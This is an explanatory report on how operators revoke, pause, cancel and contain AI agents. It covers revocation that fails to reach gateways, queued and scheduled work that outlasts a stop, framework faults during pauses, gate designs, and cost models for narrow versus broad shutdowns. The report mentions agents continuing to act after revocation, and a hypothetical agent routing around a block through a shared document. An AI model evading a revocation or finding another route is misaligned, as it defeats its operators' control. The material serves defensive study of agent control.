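Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud servers with eight gateways to test the gap between C3 and C4. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it to four gateways. The researchers then tried 225 calls that would each create a file or a database entry.

When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. For the fault runs, the researchers blocked the connection from one receiver to its four gateways and left everything else running. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the process appeared to have reached C3. But its gateways allowed 112 calls, all of which took effect. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways installed the block and refused every call.

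The result was the same in all 30 fault runs and in 30 more on a second set of servers. The researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the four cut-off gateways in advance, so the figure of 49.78 percent follows from the design, and repeating the test does not make it an estimate of how often revocations fail. The test shows that a working identity provider can correctly report delivery while real effects continue.

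In a smaller test, different enforcement software, Open Policy Agent, also let calls through (112 of 225). This makes it less likely that a flaw in the researchers' own gateways caused the problem.

### A live agent after revocation

The calls in those tests came from a fixed list. In a further test, an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own calls while working on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call and ran each task twice under each condition:

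| | Block reached the gateways | Block did not reach the gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects after revocation | 0 | 145 |

The 145 effects were 66 changes to files and 79 to databases. They occurred in 16 of the 20 runs; in the other four, the agents stopped or only read data. When the block did not arrive, agents could carry on working, so they made far more calls. Agents that met a refusal made fewer than two further calls per run on average.

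That is mildly reassuring for an operator worried that a refused agent will keep looking for another route. But the agents all ran on one older model and completed only 4 of the 60 task runs, which included runs without a revocation. A more capable agent might try harder, so the results are better evidence of what happens when a block is missing than of how agents usually respond to one.

### When a receipt is missing

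Operators can use missing receipts to identify gateways that may still be open, but resending the revocation by another route may not help. Liu and colleagues found that polling could deliver a revocation that was still waiting, but not one that a receiver had already acknowledged as a pushed message, because the identity provider treated it as delivered and stopped offering it. They suggest keeping the message available until the gateways confirm the block, or letting gateways read revocations from a separate record.

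Until the receipts arrive, the operator can pause new calls, check each one with the issuer or end the affected tasks. Liu and colleagues do not recommend one choice for every case. Suppose the invoice company has withdrawn A2's permission to make payments, but one payment gateway has not confirmed the revocation. Pausing new calls to that gateway would delay some legitimate payments but prevent A2 from making new ones there. For a gateway that only reads the ledger, checking each call with the issuer would usually be enough.

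## Actions already started or scheduled

A revocation can reach every gateway and still come too late to stop some of A2's actions. Suppose that at 9:55 A2 schedules 40 e-mails for noon, each giving a supplier the wrong bank details. At 10:00 the operator withdraws A2's permission to send e-mail, and every gateway confirms the block within a minute. The mail service still sends the messages at noon, because it accepted them before the revocation and no new request has to pass through a gateway.

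### Pending work in the revocation target

The revocation target consists of future actions. It includes the 40 messages, regardless of when A2 made its call, because their effects have not happened yet. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect its "effect frontier". Work that has not reached this point is still pending, and the operator can in principle stop it.

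| Pending work | In the invoice case | Why it can outlast the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel tool call | A2 changes a supplier's record and sends an e-mail in the same step | The e-mail is already under way when the operator steps in |
| Queued message | An e-mail waits for delivery | The mail service has already accepted it |
| Scheduled job | A reminder goes out every Friday | A scheduler starts the job without A2 |
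| Reservation | A payment provider sets aside 480 euros for a supplier | The provider may complete the payment without checking A2's permission again |
| Task handed to another provider | A mailing firm sends out notices for A2 | The firm uses its own programs and credentials |

Of this work, the operator meant to stop only A2's supplier messages that contain bank details, not the reserved payment or a queued e-mail that only confirms an invoice. Emptying the whole queue would also stop legitimate messages, but leaving it alone would let the harmful ones out. To stop only the harmful ones, the operator has to be able to read the queued messages or find them by a task ID that each one carries.

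A scheduled job needs particular care because it keeps producing new work. If the operator deletes this Friday's reminder but not the job that creates it, another will follow a week later. Zhu and Wang, whose method for revoking shared authority was discussed earlier, count such a job as unfinished work even when it has no message waiting.

### What the usual ways of stopping leave behind

Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The operator cancels the agent's task and gets a success reply, then revokes its token and confirms that the agent's program has ended. Although all three steps worked, a program elsewhere can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect.

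Each step closes off only part of the work:

- Cancelling the task sends a request. Under MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents give each other work, a successful reply means that the other system has accepted or attempted the cancellation. Subtasks and prepared actions may continue.
- Ending the process stops one program. Queues, timers and other companies' systems keep whatever that program gave them.
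- Revoking the token withdraws one credential. Any token the agent exchanged it for may survive, as noted earlier, and so may a job that never checks the first token again.

Whether a revocation stops an action already started or scheduled depends largely on when the service checks permission. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check when they accept a request from those that check when they carry it out. A service that checks on acceptance will complete an accepted request whatever the operator withdraws afterwards. If the service offers no way to cancel the request, the operator can't add one from outside.

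Santos-Grueiro demonstrated the problem on three widely used systems. In each test, a request or message passed its permission check and then had to wait. While it waited, the permission or the queue changed and the system reported success, but the old work still resumed.

| System | The change | What the earlier work then did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers | Someone withdraws a permission | Saved its change in 30 of 30 runs | Check permission again just before saving |
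| NATS, a messaging system | Someone empties a queue, which then shows no messages | Published a further message in 30 of 30 runs | Wait for programs that have already received a message |
| Kafka, a system for streams of data | Every server applies the removal of a write permission | Added its data in 10 of 10 runs | Block new requests and wait for earlier ones to finish |

With the repairs in place, none of the forbidden effects occurred, and all the legitimate test work still finished. The tests paused each request at the worst moment, so the 100 percent rates show that the fault is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

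The Kafka result is the most surprising because every server had the new rule, unlike the stale gateways in the previous section. But one server had already checked the request under the old rule and did not check it again. Santos-Grueiro therefore separates two conditions for ending an authorisation: nobody can use it to start anything new, and nothing already started under it can cause an effect the company would reject. Actions the company would accept, such as sending a queued confirmation without bank details, can still go ahead.

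### Pausing, cancelling and timing out an agent

An operator who isn't sure what A2 is doing might pause it before revoking anything. Most agent frameworks let an operator pause a run for human approval, cancel it or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether actions wait or stop when an operator uses these functions.

The study covered six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The main tests used small scripted programs instead of an AI model. These programs requested actions in a fixed order and recorded exactly when each took effect, so any fault came from the framework and not from a model's choices.

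| What the operator does | Fault | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for approval | A parallel action takes effect during the pause | All five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Approves and resumes | An action from before the pause happens a second time | Both versions of LangGraph, but none of the other three tested |
| Cancels the run | A tool acts after the framework reports the run as cancelled | All six, though in some only with certain kinds of tool |
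| Sets a time limit | A tool acts after the program reports that time ran out | Both versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run. A separate fault is that it reports a timeout only after the late action has finished.

The first fault is the most serious for an operator. Suppose A2 decides in one step to change a supplier's bank details, which needs a clerk's approval, and to e-mail the supplier about the change, which in this company also needs approval. The framework pauses the part of the program that is waiting for the clerk, but the part that sends the e-mail keeps running, so the supplier has the message by the time the clerk clicks "reject". This happens however quickly the clerk responds, because in these tests the parallel action finished before the framework let anyone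 answer.

Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions parallel to the approval request in the same step ran. The pause held back all 331 parallel actions due in later steps and all 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path. It therefore prevents the next step from starting but does not interrupt the current one.

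Cancelling a run can also fail to stop a tool, because tools often run in a separate thread, a part of a program that can continue on its own. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the run as cancelled, but the thread finishes its work. In the three Python frameworks where Khan tested this, tools written to be interruptible by the framework stopped cleanly. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even tools written this way kept running.

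Saving an agent's progress more carefully solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, software that records each finished step so that a program can resume after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat finished actions, but parallel actions still took effect during a pause, and some tools acted after a cancellation or time limit. The behaviour during a pause doesn't contradict Temporal's documentation, which includes no guarantee that waiting in one branch will pause the others.

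### How often real models trigger the fault

The parallel-action fault needs a model that requests several actions at once. Khan had four models work on three tasks that had tended to produce such requests, using LangGraph with an approval pause:

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
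| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model grouped its requests in the risky way, the action took effect during the pause. The differences between models therefore come from how they group their requests. DeepSeek's model never used the risky grouping in these runs.

The fault looked much rarer on tasks that Khan had not written. In customer service episodes from τ-bench, an established benchmark for agents, GPT-4o and Claude often looked up several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. The 215 faults had come from groups of requests that combined a change with a harmless lookup, and none of the 71 τ-bench groups that included a change did this. GPT-4o put two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 groups, while Claude never did.

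On ordinary work, then, the fault mostly stays hidden, but that depends on a habit of the model that the framework doesn't enforce. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two independent changes, such as releasing new software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. An invoice agent that updates a record and notifies the supplier does this kind of job. The models tested are older, so a company should test the one it uses.

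Public bug reports provide some supporting evidence from real use. Khan found 13 that directly described failures of these functions, mostly problems with resuming a run or with several approvals pending at once. None described an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. That may be because people don't notice such cases or blame the tool for them, but the reports don't establish how common the fault is.

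### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each effect may go ahead. A short piece of code around each tool asks the gate for permission and acts only if the gate releases the request. The gate identifies each request by its run and by a label for the intended effect, such as "notice for invoice 812". It follows four rules:

1. Hold any effect that needs approval until a person decides.
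2. Refuse an effect that a person has rejected, even if the agent asks again.
3. Refuse to release the same effect twice in one run.
4. Refuse everything from a run that someone has cancelled, including late requests from leftover threads.

The framework can still run its steps in the wrong order, but that now affects only when the request reaches the gate. In the 1,200 live runs, no action got through during a pause once SoundGate was in place. In another 20 benchmark episodes, SoundGate approved every change immediately, and all 20 went through with a typical delay of about a millisecond. The gate holds individual effects rather than the whole agent, so A2 could keep reading the ledger while an e-mail waited.

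An action must keep the same label when the agent repeats it. If A2's program creates a new label for each attempt, the gate will treat a second copy of the e-mail as a new message. If two different e-mails share a label, the gate will refuse the second, which is inconvenient but safer than sending something twice.

All this holds only if every effect passes through the gate, because a tool that someone forgot to connect to it can act without being checked. Khan also tested a setup in which the operating system refused every network connection from a tool except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, so somebody is likely to notice. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same computer need further restrictions.

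A gate also can't control an effect after releasing it. If A2's message has already left for the mail service's queue, cancelling A2's run at the gate won't bring it back. The company needs the cooperation of whoever holds the message to recall it.

### Retiring one source of authority

Zhu and Wang propose a way to follow authority into queues and other companies' systems. They call the result root-scoped authorization quiescence. The "root" is a source of authority, such as a clerk's permission for A2 to write to suppliers, and quiescence means that this source can no longer cause any new protected effect. Other work can continue. The process has five parts:

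1. The company permanently records that the source has ended. Nobody can issue or widen authority under it from then on. The same record fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them under the old authority.
2. Each service installs a block at the point where it commits to an effect. It refuses anything that still relies on the old source, even if the agent scheduled it earlier.
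3. Each service accounts for effects that it accepted before installing its block, and provides a receipt for each.
4. The company finds out what happened to every message that was in transit.
5. Shared work ends unless it can switch to another source that is sufficient by itself, through the explicit switch described in the section on delegation.

The first two steps can't happen at the same instant everywhere. If the company retires the clerk's permission at ten o'clock and the mail service installs its block a minute later, the service may accept a message in between. The process doesn't undo that message, but it requires the mail service to report it. The service only has to know whether it accepted the message before or after its own block, so the companies' clocks don't have to agree.

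Messages in transit need a separate step because they may not appear in either the sender's or the receiver's queue. Suppose A2 has sent a batch of supplier notices to a mailing firm, but the batch hasn't arrived yet. A2's outgoing queue and the firm's incoming queue are both empty, yet the suppliers may still get the notices.

Write $T$ for the messages on the fixed list, $O$ for those that the senders report having sent, and $B$ for those with a confirmed outcome at the other end. The check passes only if

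$$O = T = B,$$

and each message in $B$ has exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a block refused it, or it expired under an enforced time limit. An accepted message isn't finished yet, so the company must also account for the work it started. The check compares individual messages because totals can mislead. If one message got lost and another arrived twice, the totals would still match.

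As with credentials, how precisely an operator can revoke a permission depends on how the company divided up authority beforehand. Revoking a permission that covers only messages containing bank details would match what the operator wants to stop much more closely than revoking one that also covers payments.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot be determined

The process ends in one of three verdicts:

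- Stopped. Every listed service has installed its block and accounted for its work, and every message has an outcome.
- Not stopped. There is clear evidence of something still active, such as a queued message that can go out under the old authority.
- Cannot be determined. Nobody has found anything active, but some of the evidence is missing or contradictory.

One known piece of active work is enough for a verdict of "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. Neither of the last two verdicts becomes "stopped" just because time has passed. If the mailing firm doesn't answer for a week, the state of its queue is still unknown.

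The third verdict is unavoidable for a service that reveals nothing, for the same reason that a receiver's records alone can't prove a revocation complete. If the mailing firm neither lists its pending work nor offers a block, the company receives the same information whether A2's work there is finished or a delayed notice will go out tomorrow. To tell the two apart, the company needs something more from the firm, such as a list of pending jobs, a working block or an enforced time limit.

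The third verdict may be common, since a cancellation reply under MCP or Agent2Agent doesn't supply the evidence this method requires. The operator can still use it to identify which provider to call. In the meantime, the company might warn suppliers not to act on new bank details from that firm.

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 cases, the same set that included the two on shared authority. The central comparison used a separate program that had already scheduled an effect before the controller intervened:

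| Intervention | Cases | What happened to the scheduled effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both, after a reply confirming the cancellation |
| Source retired, but no block at the service | 1 | Accepted |
| Source retired and block installed | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, with a restart or an out-of-date program | 2 | Refused in both |

This shows that the block at the service was the step that stopped the effect. Of the 17 cases, six ended in "stopped", three in "not stopped" and two in "cannot be determined". The other six covered cancellation alone and specific rules, such as refusing to reopen a message that already had an outcome. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

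The researchers chose the expected outcomes in advance and used no real outside services. The results therefore support the logic of the method but do not show how many providers could take part or how long a revocation would take. The formal guarantee also assumes a complete list of services. If A2 had been using an unlisted mailing firm, the verdict could have been "stopped" while that firm kept sending notices.

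### Half-finished transactions

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause problems of its own. Suppose A2 has to record an invoice, submit the payment and notify the supplier. If the operator stops it just after the payment, the supplier gets the money without being notified. If the operator stops it while it is waiting for the payment provider's reply, nobody at the company knows whether the payment went through.

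Running the whole task again might pay the supplier twice, while abandoning it might leave the invoice unpaid. Asking the provider doesn't always settle the matter, because it may report no payment when the request is still on its way or its records are out of date. According to Zhu and colleagues, it is safer to wait until a late payment is no longer possible, or to repeat the request with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the provider recognise a repeat. Repeating the request is safe only while the provider still has a record of the key. The company can also finish any steps that don't depend on the answer, or hand the case to a person.

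They tested such choices on simulated services. In 37 cases without a language model, a planner that looked several steps ahead completed 28, as did three other methods. Two language models then worked through another 58 cases under a safety check that blocked risky actions. The models completed 9 when they received only the evidence and 30 when they also received the planner's advice. The study didn't test whether advice from simple rules would have helped as much. Still, the low number completed without advice is a good reason not to leave a half-finished payment to a model's judgement alone.

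Sometimes the best option is to reverse what the agent has done. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, an old idea from database research. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. The compensating action is a new action and can fail. The order of these actions may also matter, since the company shouldn't delete a supplier's record while a payment that relies on it is pending.

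*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's work may require coordination if several agents' actions overlap. For example, if A2 enters a wrong account number and A1 then uses it to pay an invoice, restoring the record won't recover the payment.

Revocation can also remove the permission needed to clean up. An operator who disables A2 completely, for example, prevents it from cancelling its own payments. In the *Five-Plane* architecture, a rule that permits an action under some condition also permits its reversal if the condition later fails. *Agent libOS* (2026), by contrast, treats any compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. Requiring separate authorisation seems better when A2 itself is at fault, because an agent that entered the wrong account number might also refund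 the wrong supplier. A clerk or another agent could do the cleanup under a separate, narrow permission.

### Effects that nobody can undo

No compensating action can reverse some effects, such as an e-mail that a supplier has already read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that payments and messages often can't literally be undone because they are outside the agent's control. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. None measured how well rollback works for a tool's external effects once the agent's authority has lapsed, as it has after a revocation.

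It is therefore better to delay such effects. *Cordon* (2026) groups the steps of a task into one transaction and holds their outside effects until the whole task passes a check. *Atomix* (2026) does something similar for individual tools. In a test with irreversible actions, it held back all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. The test came with a rule for what counted as invalid, but the invoice company may not discover that an account number is wrong until a supplier complains.

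Even without such a rule, a delay gives the operator more time. If A2 sends five e-mails a minute and the company holds each one for ten minutes, about 50 messages are waiting at any moment, and the operator can still stop all of them. But every legitimate e-mail also arrives ten minutes late, which is probably acceptable for invoice notices, though not for a one-time sign-in code.

Messages that have already gone out can only be corrected. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who finds a bad record can list everything that followed from it. If A2 took the wrong account number from a saved note, the company could use that link to find every supplier who received it. Someone other than A2 would then have to send the correction, because the operator's rule now forbids A2 to send suppliers any bank details, even correct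 ones.

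## Choosing how much to switch off

An operator can correct a wrong account number after it reaches a supplier but cannot recall it, so the operator has little time to choose between a narrow stop and a broad one.

### Five options for the invoice company

Suppose, using invented figures, that in the next hour A1, A2 and A3 would each read the ledger 60 times, send 30 e-mails and submit 10 payments. Twelve of A2's e-mails and the notes on three of its payments would give suppliers wrong bank details. A2's other messages would contain no bank details, so the revocation target is those 15 actions. Disabling A2's identity would stop everything A2 does. The company can also withdraw A2's e-mail permission, but it cannot switch off A2's payments alone.

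The operator could instead add a content rule that blocks any e-mail from A2 whose text contains an account number. The rule lets through two of the bad e-mails and blocks one good one because its order number looks like an account number.

To compare the options, the operator needs a value for $k$, the harm of one missed bad action measured in blocked legitimate actions. If a blocked action costs a clerk two minutes and a wrong account number takes 100 minutes to sort out, $k$ is 50. The cost of an option is then

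$$\text{cost} = \text{over-revocation} + k \times \text{under-revocation}.$$

| What the operator uses | Legitimate actions blocked | Bad actions missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 285 | 0 | $285$ |
| Shared mail credential | 78 | 3 | $78 + 3k$ |
| A2's identity | 85 | 0 | $85$ |
| A2's e-mail permission | 18 | 3 | $18 + 3k$ |
| Content rule on A2's e-mails | 1 | 5 | $1 + 5k$ |

Disabling the shared mail credential, for example, stops 90 e-mails, 78 of them legitimate, and misses the three payment notes. Withdrawing A2's e-mail permission misses the same three notes but blocks 60 fewer legitimate e-mails, so it is better for any $k$. If only A2 is at fault, disabling A2's identity is also better than disabling the template for any $k$.

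That leaves three options. The content rule and the e-mail permission are equally good when $1 + 5k = 18 + 3k$, or $k = 8.5$. The e-mail permission and A2's identity are equally good when $18 + 3k = 85$, or $k \approx 22.3$. The content rule is best when $k$ is below 8.5, the e-mail permission when $k$ is between 8.5 and about 22.3, and A2's identity when $k$ is higher. At the clerk's value of 50, the operator should disable A2.

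The first threshold depends heavily on how well the rule works. If it missed four bad e-mails instead of two, the threshold would fall from 8.5 to 4.25. Counting every blocked action equally is also a simplification, because a late payment usually matters more than a late ledger read.

### If the template may be at fault

So far, only A2 has been faulty. Now let $p$ be the probability that the mistake is in the template, in which case A1 and A3 would each take 15 bad actions too. Disabling A2 would miss all 30 of them, while disabling the template would stop them and block 30 fewer legitimate actions than before. The expected costs are

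$$\text{A2's identity: } 85 + 30kp, \qquad \text{template: } 285 - 30p.$$

At $k = 50$, these are equal when $1{,}530p = 200$, or when $p$ is about 13 percent. Above that, disabling the template has the lower expected loss, so an operator can be right to stop all three agents even if they think A2 is probably the only faulty one.

The operator could also disable both A2's identity and the shared mail credential. A1 and A3 could then read the ledger and make payments but not send e-mail.

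| What the operator disables, at $k = 50$ | Cost if only A2 is at fault | Cost if the template is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| A2's identity | 85 | 1,585 |
| A2's identity and the mail credential | 145 | 421 |
| Template | 285 | 255 |

The combination has the lowest expected cost of the three when $p$ is between about 5 and 46 percent. The mail credential was a poor choice by itself, but here it limits the damage if A1 and A3 are faulty.

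These thresholds don't depend on how long the stop lasts, because all the losses grow at the same rate over time. The operator should therefore update $p$ as evidence comes in. If a search of A1's and A3's notes finds no trace of the wrong number, $p$ may drop far enough for the operator to restore both agents within minutes.

### Reasons to start narrow

The strongest reason not to switch off a whole agent is continuity of service. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Kolt for the point that terminating an agent may be impractical where it would cause significant economic loss. Invoices can usually wait an hour, but there may be no substitute ready for an agent that schedules hospital staff or balances a power grid.

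A broad stop can also disable the tools the operator needs to investigate. Microsoft warns that some of its own products may fail without agent identities, including agents in Security Copilot, its AI security product, and an agent that helps administrators improve their access policies. Other features may fail silently, so the help desk gets more calls just when the security team is busiest. This is a good reason to avoid blocking every agent in an organisation, but little reason to avoid disabling one template for a few minutes.

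Restoring service may take much longer than stopping it. Exchange Online can take 35 to 40 minutes to recognise that an account is active again, so a stop meant to last ten minutes could last most of an hour. Human review can also cause delays. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, includes "containments" that withdraw some or all of a user's or agent's access. Some end when the user passes a check, but others stay in place until the security team has reviewed the case, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager. If the team works only office hours, a containment imposed on Friday evening might last until Monday.

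A narrow stop also helps locate the fault, because A1 and A3 keep running. If they make no mistakes in the next hour, the fault is probably in A2. But any mistakes they do make will affect suppliers. Holding the two agents' e-mails in a queue for a clerk to check would provide much the same information with less risk.

### Reasons to stop broadly first

A broad stop can be much faster because the operator doesn't have to write or test anything. If the operator spends ten minutes preparing a content rule while A2 keeps running, A2 will take about 2.5 bad actions. At $k = 50$, the loss from these actions is 125, more than the loss from disabling A2 for the whole hour. The loss from disabling A2 for just those ten minutes would be about 14. Even an operator who intends to use the content rule should therefore disable A2 while preparing it.

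The operator may also have the wrong agent. Suppose the logs are incomplete and there is a probability $q$ that A1 or A3, and not A2, is the single faulty agent. Disabling A2 would then block 100 legitimate actions and miss 15 bad ones, for a cost of 850 at $k = 50$. Disabling the template would still cost 285. The template is the better choice once

$$85(1 - q) + 850q > 285,$$

that is, once $q$ exceeds about 26 percent. The best automated method among the tracing studies described earlier named the wrong agent in about 26 percent of cases, so an operator who relied on it alone would have little reason to prefer the narrower stop. A log that records a separate credential for each agent should do much better.

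A narrow stop is even weaker if the agent finds another route. Suppose A2 responds to each blocked e-mail by putting the bank details in a shared document. Neither the content rule nor revoking the e-mail permission would then prevent any of the 15 bad actions, and disabling A2's identity would be best for any $k$ above 5.6, rather than only above 22.3. Some agents are more likely to do this than others, and the live test described earlier used an older model, so its results are a poor guide to more capable ones.

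The case for a broad stop is much weaker when the harm is minor. If A2 were misspelling suppliers' names, $k$ might be below 1, and stopping its payments would be hard to justify. A broad stop also needs someone to end it. When the problem is wrong bank details, stopping broadly first works well if the company can investigate and restore the agents within the hour, but poorly if nobody is available until Monday.

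*AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)*, which deals with far more dangerous incidents, takes a middle position by matching the response to severity. When an AI system works against its operators, the paper recommends closer monitoring and isolating particular systems in less severe cases, and shutting down networks and cutting off computing power in more severe ones. An operator who follows this approach would start with a broad stop when the incident is already serious, without trying each narrower measure first.

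### Reducing an agent's authority

An operator can stop an agent broadly without stopping it completely. If the company built the missing switch for payments, the operator could put A2 in a read-only mode by withdrawing its permissions to send e-mail and submit payments. This would block 18 legitimate e-mails and seven legitimate payments and miss nothing, for a cost of 25. It would always be better than disabling A2's identity, and it would be the best option for A2 once $k$ exceeds 4.8.

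Read-only mode is even more useful when the template is under suspicion. If only A2 is at fault, putting all three agents in read-only mode leads to a loss of 105, compared with 285 for disabling the template. If the template is at fault, the losses are 75 and 255. The loss is 180 lower in each case because ledger reads continue. At $k = 50$, restricting all three agents is better than restricting A2 alone once $p$ exceeds about 5 percent. Because this threshold is low, a company with a read-only switch should probably use it on the whole family at the first sign of a shared fault.

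Blycha and colleagues propose this kind of narrowing in their architecture for putting agents under legal contracts. When full termination would cause significant loss, the system reduces the agent's scope instead. Unusual behaviour, such as opening new outbound connections, can trigger the same reduction before the agent has broken any term of its contract. The parties agree in advance on which events end an agent's authority, and on any period for giving notice or fixing the problem.

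Agreeing on the terms beforehand avoids an argument during an incident, but a notice period could let a fault like A2's do more harm. At 15 bad actions an hour, a 24-hour period would allow 360 of them. The contract could avoid this by letting the operator restrict the agent immediately and applying the notice period only to full termination.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to reduce an agent's authority when its behaviour gets worse: less autonomy, a narrower range of actions, lower numerical limits or more approvals. The study doesn't test these responses, and they would not all suit A2. A limit of ten e-mails an hour, for example, would block good and bad messages in about the same proportion, so around four bad ones would still go out. A limit on the size of payments makes more sense when the danger is a single large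 loss.

The systems around the agent also have to support such changes while it is running. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* includes an operation called "Narrow", which lets an agent continue with fewer capabilities, if necessary for only one tool call. Every component that checks the agent's permissions has to receive the reduced set. If the payment gateway keeps the old set, A2 can still make payments even though the other components restrict it to read-only access.

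*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined allowed this, but they largely lacked deterministic enforcement, meaning checks that give the same answer every time. Their users may be able to revoke a permission easily but not count on the revocation being enforced.

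### CrowdStrike's kill switch

The security company CrowdStrike launched a switch for stopping agents on November 3, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch blocks an agent's access to its AI models through a connected gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. At launch, CrowdStrike was still developing controls for identities, cloud services, applications and browsers.

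CrowdStrike's kill switch for AI agents is deliberately all-or-nothing. The company's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, called it "very binary" (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*). A person decides when to cut off an agent and when to restore it.

For A2, the switch would have nearly the same effect as disabling its identity, and the company would lose the same 85 legitimate actions in the next hour. The switch only has to block one connection, so it should be quick to use, and it works even if nobody knows all the credentials A2 holds. However, those credentials stay valid, so a thief who had copied one could still use it. An agent that could reach a model without going through the gateway might also keep working.

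CrowdStrike's descriptions differ on how much the switch does. In its announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) presents control over model access as a foundation for wider containment later. On its product page, the company says the switch uses its software on each computer to terminate agents and prevent them from running again. EconoTimes reported at launch that termination on the computer was planned but had no date. A customer should stop a test agent to find out which of these functions its version has.

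Neither function would recall work that an agent has already passed to another system. *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (EditorDavid, 2026) quotes Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, who compares a kill switch to an emergency brake, "not a rewind button". She adds that the switch's value depends on how quickly someone notices the problem and which systems the switch covers.

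### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing an AI system the Act classifies as high-risk be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in a particular case.

The article requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but doesn't specify whether a stop should be narrow or broad. The words "safe state" may require more than halting the agent. An agent that stops halfway through a payment isn't necessarily in a safe state, so a provider might need to combine a stop button with a procedure for unfinished work.

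These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the earlier date was August 2, 2026.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

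An agent that only sends invoice notices and pays suppliers would probably be in neither group. If the same company used an agent to screen job applicants, it would probably be in the first group.

### Rehearsing a revocation

The calculations above need numbers that a company rarely has during an incident. It can collect many of them beforehand, mostly without interrupting work.

The easiest way to start is with a policy that records what it would block without blocking anything. Microsoft's report-only mode does this for sign-ins. An administrator can set a policy to block all agent identities and leave it in report-only mode for, say, a week. The administrator may then find agents that nobody had thought of, such as one that prepares the payroll. Microsoft also advises checking the logs for an identity's recent activity before disabling it.

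A report-only policy for sign-ins logs token requests, not tool calls, so a single entry might represent 100 actions that would be blocked if the policy were enforced. To estimate over-revocation, the company has to match these entries with its gateway's records of tool calls.

The company can test a content rule in the same way, if its gateway can log matches without blocking them. In the invoice case, the rule would mark 11 of A2's 30 e-mails, and a clerk who read them would find that ten were bad and one was fine. To find the two bad e-mails the rule missed, the clerk would have to read the other 19. A normal week may have no bad e-mails, so the company should add test messages with account numbers written in different ways, including with spaces and in attachments.

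Neither test shows whether a real block would work. For that, the company needs a test agent with the same template, tools and kinds of credential as A2, but with its own identity and mail credential, and with every message going to an internal address. The exercise could run as follows:

1. Start the agent on a series of tasks, and have it schedule one e-mail for later.
2. Disable it, and record the time.
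3. Record when its last e-mail arrives, and whether the scheduled one does.
4. Check whether it tries another tool after the refusal.
5. Restore it, and record how long it takes to start working again.

The second and third steps measure the interval between withdrawing authority and the agent stopping, which Blycha and colleagues' design records for every revocation. At A2's rate of 15 bad actions an hour, a 15-minute interval would let through about four more bad actions and add nearly 200 to the cost of the stop at $k = 50$.

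The person on duty at night should run the exercise at least once, using only their normal permissions. They may find that they can disable one agent but not its template, or that only a colleague on holiday can restore the agent. The company should also agree on values of $k$ for its main kinds of harm before an incident, so that the operator on duty only has to estimate how likely it is that the other agents share the fault.
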